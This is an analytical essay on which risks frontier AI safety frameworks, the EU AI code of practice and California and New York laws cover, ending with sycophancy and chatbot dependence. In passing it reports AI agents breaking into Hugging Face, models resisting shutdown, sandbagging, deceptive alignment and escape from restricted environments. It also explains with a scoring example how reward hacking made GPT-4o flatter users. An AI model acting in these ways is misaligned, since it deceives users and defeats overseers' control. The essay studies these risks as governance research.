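A safety framework is a set of promises that, if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, the company will take certain precautions before going further. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, promoted the idea in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who helped develop the policy, describes the original hope that a company would hurry to build protections once it had publicly called an ability unsafe without them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve companies with one.

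OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets thresholds for capabilities such as helping with biological and chemical research. A model reaches the "High" threshold for this capability if it could give novices (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021.

Next, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Automated tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and a worrying score can lead to slower checks such as laboratory studies. A group of senior staff then advises the company's leaders on whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. If they aren't, OpenAI has promised not to release the model. At a higher threshold, "Critical",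 the company also needs adequate safeguards during development.

These safety frameworks depend on tests that a company can finish before it releases a model. The results also have to depend mainly on the model, so that the company can compare them with a threshold set in advance. Hacking skills suit this kind of test well, but slow effects, such as doctors losing skills from relying on AI, don't.

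### Five criteria

OpenAI made this preference explicit in version 2 of its framework, which tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means that nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. "Instantaneous or irremediable" means that people feel the harm at once or cannot feasibly remedy it.

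The loss of skill among clinicians who detect tumours with AI help would fail at least two of OpenAI's five criteria, however many patients it affected. The risk is plausible, and if the same loss occurred across several national health systems, the missed tumours could conceivably harm thousands of people. But OpenAI's "measurable" criterion refers to tests of what a model can do, and here the change is in the doctor. The harm also builds up slowly, and hospitals could remedy it by retraining their staff.

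The criteria can exclude intended harms too, even very severe ones. In version 2, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to a new list, "research categories", which it studies but doesn't formally track. OpenAI cited the difficulty of obtaining fissile material and the fact that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

OpenAI also stopped formally tracking most of the behaviour that people usually mean by loss of control. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had tracked "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself and survive outside the company's systems as well as its ability to do AI research. Of these, Version 2 kept only the ability to do AI research, as "AI self-improvement". OpenAI considered the threat models for the other abilities too immature and made them research categories,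 alongside sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests) and undermining safeguards. Version 2 had been in force for 15 months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company did take some precautions against loss of control. For example, it required safeguards against misalignment before using a model with "High" hacking skills widely inside the company.

It makes sense to demand the strongest evidence before release for sudden and irreversible harms, because a company can't undo a pandemic the way it can correct a chatbot that flatters its users. This is a weaker argument for giving less priority to gradual harms that are also hard to undo in practice. Passive loss of control, for example, might meet the "irremediable" criterion, but it isn't on OpenAI's list.

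### The lists, version by version

The table gives the main risks in each version. OpenAI and Anthropic dated their documents, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists the dates of all four versions of its framework.

| Company and version | Date | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Catastrophic misuse; models acting autonomously against their designers' intent |
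| OpenAI beta | 18 December 2023 | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; model autonomy |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine learning research |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Misuse; deceptive alignment |
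| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation and models that resist shutdown |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Catastrophic risks, through regular risk reports |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Merges misalignment with machine learning research |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Keeps the risk reports |

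Biological weapons and cyberattacks appear most consistently in the frameworks. Loss of control always appears in some form, but the companies have repeatedly changed how they describe it. Google DeepMind first used the term "autonomy". According to AGORA's database summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, version 2.0 covered deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The next version added the risk of models resisting shutdown.

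In April 2026, Google DeepMind put misalignment and machine learning research into one risk domain, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI had linked the two a year earlier, when it kept AI self-improvement on its main list of risks partly because a sudden acceleration in research could threaten human control. Tests of research skill may have become a stand-in for tests of loss of control because they are easier to run. An evaluator can give a model an engineering task and mark the result, but it is much harder to find out whether a model would resist its operators if the model can tell that it is being tested.

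Loss of control is the only unintended consequence in the table. Bias, dependence and job loss don't appear.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion was the category closest to an effect on users. In the 2023 beta of its framework, OpenAI rated a model "medium" if its writing was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and "critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Under that version, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place.

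OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI explained that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society and that persuasion did not fit the criteria for inclusion. It referred to its definition of severe harm but didn't specify which of the five criteria persuasion failed.

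The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced by OpenAI's argument for removing persuasion. The post also reports output from o3, an OpenAI model, that described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended putting persuasion back. A model's output is weak evidence about its developer's policy, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because OpenAI had already written a scale for persuasion and so must once have thought that some kind of measurement was possible.

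Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new tests, including studies with human participants.

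The two companies disagreed about whether testing for manipulation before release is worth much. OpenAI restated its position in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in that document, so the subject had returned under another name. OpenAI set three severity tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It argued that monitoring after release would probably deal with influence operations better than testing beforehand.

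OpenAI has a point, because although a study with participants can show that a conversation changes people's minds, the effect on an election also depends on how many voters the messages reach and what the other side does. But tests for biological weapons have a similar weakness. An attacker with a model that answers laboratory questions correctly still needs materials, equipment and practice, yet OpenAI accepts such tests as good enough to act on. The better explanation for the different treatment is that a successful biological attack would kill people quickly, while manipulation usually works slowly and through many small effects.

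Even Google DeepMind's broader list leaves out most effects on users, because its definition is about misuse. It would cover a propagandist who uses a model to change voters' beliefs, but probably not a companion chatbot that makes lonely people dependent on it without anyone intending that.

### Anthropic replaces thresholds with reports

Anthropic changed the commitments in its policy more than the risks the policy covers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 weakened that commitment by no longer requiring Anthropic to pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

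Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the old structure with recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular risk reports, and provides for outside review. Version 3.4, in place by July 2026, keeps this structure.

GovAI thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it would not follow in practice. It valued the roadmap and the reports for their transparency, although both relied largely on the company's own account. It worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

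One advantage of the new form for balancing attention among risks is that a risk report can discuss a danger for which nobody has yet found a good threshold, so Anthropic's staff are less limited to risks they can score. But Anthropic (2026) still presents the policy as a way to reduce catastrophic risks. It doesn't cover ordinary malfunctions or effects on users unless they become catastrophic.

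### OpenAI rewrites its rules

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced another revision of its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that the company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described tighter limits on what models could access from inside the company's research systems. OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it improved its safeguards.

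OpenAI was still using the old framework two weeks later. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it announced that Astra was the first of its models to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and it linked to the April 2025 announcement for the threshold. OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level, so its models seem to have advanced faster than the framework was updated.

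OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives the clearest account of what changed. The company now prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their restricted environments to test the barriers. It monitors every internal use of these models that involves tools. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

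These changes mainly address loss of control. They also go beyond the threshold approach, in which testers mostly measure what a model can do. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence, throughout training, of how a model tends to behave, a change it made in response to agents that broke through security barriers. In principle, a company could use the same method to test for flattery or encouraging dependence, since these are also tendencies rather than skills.

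### Twelve frameworks compared

The three best-known frameworks are not unusually narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses all twelve companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and organises responsibility for them.

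Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice among its competitors on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is the finding that matters most for unintended consequences. They concentrated on predefined categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and had no process for detecting others. Unintended harm is often unpredicted too, so a fixed list is especially likely to miss it.

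The 2023 beta of OpenAI's framework has a section on "unknown unknowns", in which the company promised to keep searching for new categories of catastrophic risk. Version 2 has no such section. In it, OpenAI promises to review the tracked categories periodically, which is a weaker commitment because reviewing existing categories is easier than looking for missing ones.

Stelling and colleagues also found that plans for reducing loss-of-control risks were badly underdeveloped. Companies typically described open research questions where they would normally list safeguards. A company may therefore name a risk in its framework without knowing how to address it. Misuse is easier to address because a developer can refuse requests, monitor accounts and restrict access.

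The scores measure only written commitments, so a company that does good work without describing it would score badly. The benchmark comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. The study predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so the top score belongs to a version the company has since replaced.

### NAVER drops its two categories

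NAVER, a South Korean internet company, provided the plainest example of a two-part view of AI risk. Its *AI Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, named only two categories of risk that the company hoped to address, "loss of control" and "misuse". Neither clearly covered a biased search result or an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, unless "misuse" was read more broadly than usual.

NAVER abandoned this division in July 2026. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) sorts risks by who might be harmed (users, other members of society or the "AI service ecosystem") and what they might lose (life and physical safety, economic value, or freedom from unjust discrimination). Combining the two gives nine categories, and NAVER doesn't explain which risks would belong in one of them, the physical safety of the AI service ecosystem.

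NAVER switched from assessing models to assessing services partly because it had begun to build services from several models, some of them made by other companies, and a combination of models can cause problems that no single model would. The same model may also be harmless in one service and risky in another. Another reason was a new South Korean AI law that had taken effect in January. The switch made discrimination and economic harm natural subjects to assess, because both depend heavily on where and how people use a system.

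NAVER changed its method along with its list of risks. It now rates each service by its subject area, how widely people use it and how much harm it could do. If a service has a high potential impact in a sensitive area, NAVER assesses it before launch and continues to check it afterwards. This suits unintended consequences much better than a capability threshold does, because the checks continue while people are using the service. But NAVER doesn't say what result would stop a launch, so its commitment is vaguer even though it covers more risks.

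NAVER is one of the few companies to give unintended harm a central place in its safety framework, but at the same time it removed loss of control, one of the two dangers the framework started with. The timing is odd, because NAVER was introducing AI agents and expected them to act on their own within limits set by users. The company did say that it would examine new risks as its services changed.

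### Leaving other harms to product teams

OpenAI defends its short list by saying that other people in the company handle the rest. In version 2 of its framework, it wrote that its wider safety work covers many less severe risks and that it continues to study emotional wellbeing and bias. Google DeepMind likewise describes its framework as one part of its wider safety practices, though in its 2025 technical plan it set mistakes aside for different reasons. A company doesn't need to put every harm in the same document, and a framework that covered everything might draw attention away from biological weapons.

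Under version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework, if a model crosses a tracked threshold, a senior safety group reviews the case, the company publishes the results when it releases the model, and inadequate safeguards are supposed to prevent the release. The framework has no equivalent process for emotional wellbeing. A company can still test for sycophancy or reliance and publish the scores in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, which would show that its staff had looked for the problem. Delaying a release because of a bad score would be much stronger evidence of commitment, but version 2 sets no score for sycophancy or reliance that would require a delay.

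OpenAI published version 2 of its safety framework in April 2025, the same month in which its evaluations failed to detect that GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic. Under the framework, a minor update to a model needs a full review if its capabilities have risen unexpectedly. Greater sycophancy isn't a rise in capability, so detecting it was left to the company's ordinary checks, which missed it. The failure shows that risks handled outside the framework can be handled less reliably, although one case doesn't show that product teams are generally bad at this work, and OpenAI could improve its tests afterwards.

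The Model Spec, to which OpenAI assigned part of its work on persuasion, has since become broader. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes an October 2026 update that organised it around five values, including human agency and care. Under the update, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, which is relevant to both manipulation and dependence. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models, which were already in use, did not yet fully meet the new guidelines. By contrast, the framework would have required OpenAI to delay releasing a model that lacked adequate safeguards against helping novices make biological weapons.

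## Which risks the law names: the EU code of practice and US state laws

The preamble to the EU's AI Act describes many more dangers than weapons, hacking and loss of control, so the Act could have pushed companies to look beyond those three. The experts who turned the Act into practical guidance settled on four risks that every company following the guidance must assess. They included large-scale discrimination in their first two drafts, then dropped it from the list. Lawmakers in California and New York started with short lists.

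### The long list

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists the dangers of general-purpose AI models, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also lists weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, loss of privacy and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The recital repeats, word for word, the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about intentional misuse and unintended issues of control, so wording from a summit text with no legal force became part of a statute.

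A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Article 3 defines these as risks specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

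This definition does not depend on intent, so an unintended bias can qualify as easily as a terrorist attack, provided it is "specific" to advanced capabilities. Most of the later argument was about the word "specific".

The Act left the details to a code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they are complying. Independent experts wrote it in working groups. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Reports, led the group on technical safeguards, and Matthias Samwald led the one on identifying risks.

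### Six risks, then five, then four

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six systemic risks, including "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". It also proposed sorting risks by whether anyone intended them. Its entry on persuasion covered election interference and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", a diffuse social effect that could arise without anyone spreading propaganda.

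The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, wanted the entry on discrimination to be broader. CDT (2024) asked the drafters to remove "large-scale", because companies might otherwise give less attention to discrimination against small minorities. It also objected to "illegal", because it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applied to these models.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave two examples of how models could cause discrimination: by making important decisions about large numbers of people, and by passing discriminatory patterns on to the many products built with them. It added that the category did not include intentional misuse, which made discrimination the only one of the five listed risks that was unintended by definition.

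The third draft moved it to an appendix of other risks for "potential consideration". In the table, the dates of the first two drafts come from the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the date of the third from Maiziere's *EU’s AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the date of the final text from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

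| Version | Date | Risks that every signatory must assess | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; discrimination | On the main list |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; manipulation; discrimination; loss of human oversight | On the main list, excluding intentional misuse |
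| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; manipulation; loss of control | On an optional list |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | The same four | An example to draw on when looking for further risks |

The main list fell from six risks to four, but discrimination was the only subject dropped from it altogether. It was also the only risk on the list about ordinary unintended harm. Automated AI research lost its separate heading in the second draft because the drafters put it under loss of human oversight.

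Under the third draft, a company had to define levels of severity for each risk on the mandatory list, including a level it would consider unacceptable. It had to do this for a risk on the optional list only if it selected that risk. Dutch News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025) reported the newspaper de Volkskrant's conclusion that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT would be free to skip tests for racism and other discrimination.

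### The drafters' reasons

The most direct objection came from the lawmakers and the minister who had negotiated the AI Act. They wrote to the Commission on 25 March 2025, arguing that ranking the risks in this way contradicted the Act, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’*. Fortune (2025) reported that leading American AI companies had stepped up their lobbying against parts of the Act, and that the lawmakers feared the Commission was trying to please the Trump administration.

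A group including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights organisation 5Rights also sent a letter, *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025). The letter responds to three arguments for the change.

One reason was that the drafters wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. But according to the letter, all but one of the frameworks they cited made no meaningful attempt to address human rights or child sexual abuse material. The drafters' reliance on these frameworks seems to be an important reason for what the final list includes. Companies had chosen risks they could test for before a release, and the drafters carried that preference into the EU's guidance by starting from the companies' frameworks.

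The drafters also argued that discrimination arises mainly in finished products, so the companies that build those products should deal with it. They pointed to other laws as well, including the EU's data protection, online platform and competition rules. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) finds gaps in each of these laws. The platform rules require risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The competition rules don't require anyone to assess risks to fundamental rights.

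The AI Act's own rules for products are more relevant. Suppose a small firm uses a large company's model to build a tool that screens job applications. Recruitment is a "high-risk" use, so the firm has to manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information. CDT argued that a bias in the underlying model would fall outside this rule, because redesigning the tool doesn't change the model. That is probably too pessimistic, since the firm could test its tool with matched applications and choose another model if the results were bad. But hundreds of small firms would then be looking for the same fault, each with little information about the training data, when the model's developer could have looked for it once.

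The third argument was legal. The drafters read the Act as covering only risks that result from high-impact capabilities. On this reading, help with making a nerve agent counts because weaker models can't give it, but discrimination may not count because simple software can also discriminate. CDT replied that a model used in thousands of products does more damage than a simple program even if its bias is no worse. Under recital 110, systemic risks increase with reach as well as capability, which supports CDT's point. CDT also cited research in which larger models were more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, although they understood the dialect better. If that pattern holds for the newest models, at least one kind of bias counts even on the drafters' reading.

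The wording of Article 3, which includes the word "specific", supports the drafters, but the critics have the stronger argument about what the legislators meant, since those legislators named bias in the recital and then wrote to the Commission to complain. The strict reading also can't fully explain the timing. The second draft had already listed "specific to high-impact capabilities" among the considerations used to choose its risks, along with whether a model's developer could assess them, and the resulting list included discrimination. Between December and March the drafters applied the same test more strictly, perhaps partly because they wanted to match existing company frameworks.

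### Beyond the four

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) kept the four risks but partly reversed the demotion of the others. A company that signs the code must always include the four specified risks among those it identifies, and must also list other risks that its model might create for public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

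The code gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" for this second list, including non-discrimination, public mental health, privacy, the environment, economic security and the concentration of power. These examples cover most of what the four specified risks leave out. "Will draw upon" is also firmer wording than "potential consideration".

The company then decides which risks on the list are systemic in the legal sense. It has to consider the sources of each risk, including "discriminatory bias" and unreliable performance. It also looks at characteristics such as whether the risk grows with the number of users, develops quickly or would be hard to reverse. But three characteristics are essential, and one is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. This is the test that removed discrimination from the main list, and it still applies to every risk outside the four.

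If a risk passes, the company has to describe how the harm might come about, run tests, estimate the danger and decide whether it is acceptable. If the danger is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. None of these steps is required if the risk fails. The process is broadly the same for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The company makes that judgement about its own product, and finding that the risk isn't systemic saves it a good deal of work. But it must report to the Commission's AI Office on how it carried out the process, so officials can ask why something is missing. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, two members of the European Parliament who had followed the code closely, called the result a compromise and a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would be implemented.

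The four specified risks include unintended harm as well as deliberate harm. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which can happen without anyone intending it. The entry on weapons covered only attacks in the second draft, and they extended it to include accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The unintended harms that remain on the main list are those most likely to be sudden and catastrophic.

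### A chatbot that makes people worse

In one hypothetical case, a general-purpose chatbot has 50 million users and tends to agree with them because its developer trained it to give answers people like. Some users who are already unwell talk to it for hours a day, and it agrees with their suspicions about friends and doctors. Over several months, they become more isolated, stop their treatment or hurt themselves, which the developer did not intend.

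Recital 110 clearly describes harm of this kind, because it mentions serious consequences for public health. But it doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

Of the four risks specified in the final code, harmful manipulation comes closest to describing the chatbot's case, but it does not fit well. Samwald and colleagues define it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The chatbot distorts people's beliefs without a strategy or a target. A lawyer might argue that a model that had learned to keep people talking was pursuing its own strategy, but that would stretch the definition.

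But public mental health is one of the code's examples, so a developer that has signed the code must consider it. Whether the developer must then test for it depends again on whether the risk is "specific" to advanced capabilities. The developer could say that it isn't, because much weaker companion chatbots have attracted the same complaints, and that researchers haven't established whether chatbots cause mental illness. A critic could answer that only the most capable models hold long, convincing and personal conversations on any subject with tens of millions of people. The code supports the critic on the evidence, since its signatories recognise the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete.

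So the developer must consider the harm, but it is arguable whether it must also measure it. The duty to assess cyberattacks is clear because signatories agree to it in advance.

The answer also depends on who made the model. If a start-up had built the chatbot on another company's model, the duties in Article 55 would normally fall on that other company, which might know little about the start-up's users. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes events that lead indirectly to a death, so the model's provider might have to report one if somebody died, but this duty applies only after the harm has happened.

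### Counting casualties in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is narrower. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for dealing with "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

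- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The chatbot doesn't meet this test, for two reasons. It may well injure more than 50 people, but one at a time over months, which is hard to describe as a single incident. It also doesn't harm them in any of the three ways, since agreeing with a paranoid user isn't assault and the chatbot stays under its developer's control. SB 53 therefore doesn't require the developer to assess the risk, even if the developer expects thousands of users to be affected.

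SB 53's reporting rules depend heavily on the type of harm. A developer must tell the state about a loss of control that causes a single death or bodily injury, but not about a death that follows months of dependence on a chatbot, even though the developer may have had more warning in that case.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come about through a weapon of the kinds listed in California's law, or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

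That threshold is higher than California's, but the text was in some ways easier to apply to the chatbot. It didn't require a single incident, so injuries to separate users could be added together. Because recklessness was enough, someone could have argued that a chatbot which repeatedly encouraged suicidal users had done something that would be a crime if a person did it. The argument would not have worked for a chatbot that only flattered users. The developer could have replied that the user's part in the conversation was meaningful human intervention.

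Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The recklessness argument probably helps little under the amended version, and the chatbot falls outside it for much the same reasons as in California.

Illinois' SB 315 belongs to the same group of frontier laws. Whether its definition covers the chatbot's case would also depend on whether injuries to separate users count together, and whether the law accepts any cause of mass harm or only certain kinds, such as weapons and autonomous crimes. A low casualty threshold makes little difference if the law doesn't count the cause of the injuries.

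A narrow definition makes it fairly easy for a developer to tell what SB 53 requires, and for a state with few AI specialists to check whether the developer has done it. Legislators can also deal with other harms separately, as several states have done with laws on companion chatbots. But no one has to look for those other harms until a law covers them, and legislators usually notice a harm only after people have been hurt. The EU code's open-ended search for further risks is meant to find such harms earlier, though it relies on companies to search honestly.

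### The position in late 2026

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, providers of new general-purpose models have had to comply with the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

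The companies that signed the code also meet in a taskforce to discuss how to apply it. CADE's *GPAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the third meeting worked on forecasting when models might reach more dangerous levels of capability and on assessing harmful manipulation. Because manipulation is one of the four specified risks, and mental health and discrimination are not, companies have an additional reason to develop shared methods for it.

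The Commission could still use its new powers on those subjects. According to the code, following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, so a company could assess the four risks thoroughly and still be in breach for ignoring another. To argue this about the chatbot, the Commission would first have to show that the harm to users' mental health was specific to the model's advanced capabilities.

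## Chatbot dependence and sycophancy: unintended harm gains attention

Among the unintended consequences of AI, effects on users have most clearly gained attention recently. These effects come partly from how developers train chatbots to please people. The frontier safety laws in California and New York require little of a developer whose chatbot makes people dependent on it, but the developer can still face a lawsuit, a consumer protection inquiry or a law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. OpenAI has faced all three since the summer of 2025.

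### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, can arise during reinforcement learning. A model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The score usually combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model can raise its score by agreeing.

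In this invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main signal rewards accuracy and good advice, and the other signal is the user's approval.

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Score if approval counts for 10% | Score if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid answer when approval has the lower weight, but it favours the flattering one once approval makes up more than about 29% of the score, even though nobody asked for flattery. This is reward hacking, one of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016.

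Safety researchers had documented sycophancy well before it became news. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested five AI assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. It also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

### OpenAI withdraws an update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

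OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained the failure. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

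The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. That trial couldn't have revealed the problem, because it measured much the same approval that training had rewarded too heavily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were already studying emotional reliance.

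OpenAI's safety process was designed mainly to catch misuse, but the failure was unintended. OpenAI said the safety tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", though staff also checked the model's answers about suicide and health. It used tests for made-up facts and deception mostly to track progress rather than to block launches.

OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model that "clearly has different goals than they want for it". By Adler's description, sycophancy is misalignment as well as an unintended effect on users. This partly explains why safety researchers could study it for years without treating it as a mental health issue.

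After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. This went further than the safety framework it had published two weeks earlier, which did not require a delay for sycophancy. However, OpenAI would still decide how much sycophancy justified blocking a launch.

### Heavy use and dependence

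A bad update shows that a chatbot can become sycophantic, but it doesn't show that sycophancy harms users. *Brainrot*, a review and survey by the computer scientists Ilias Chalkidis and Anders Søgaard, collects much of the research on whether it does.

In one of the larger studies, Fang and colleagues (2025), at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants largely decided how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the study also can't show how they would have fared without it.

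Surveys have produced both positive and null results. Marriott and Pitardi (2024) surveyed almost 600 American users of AI friendship apps. Users who found their app more agreeable or more constantly available reported more signs of addiction, but neither quality had a significant effect on well-being. A stronger relationship with the AI did affect well-being, but had no significant link to addiction. The features that keep people using an app may therefore differ from those that make them feel better. Zhou and Zhang (2024) surveyed 529 members of Chinese online knowledge communities and found that emotional attachment was a better predictor of addiction than how absorbing people found the system.

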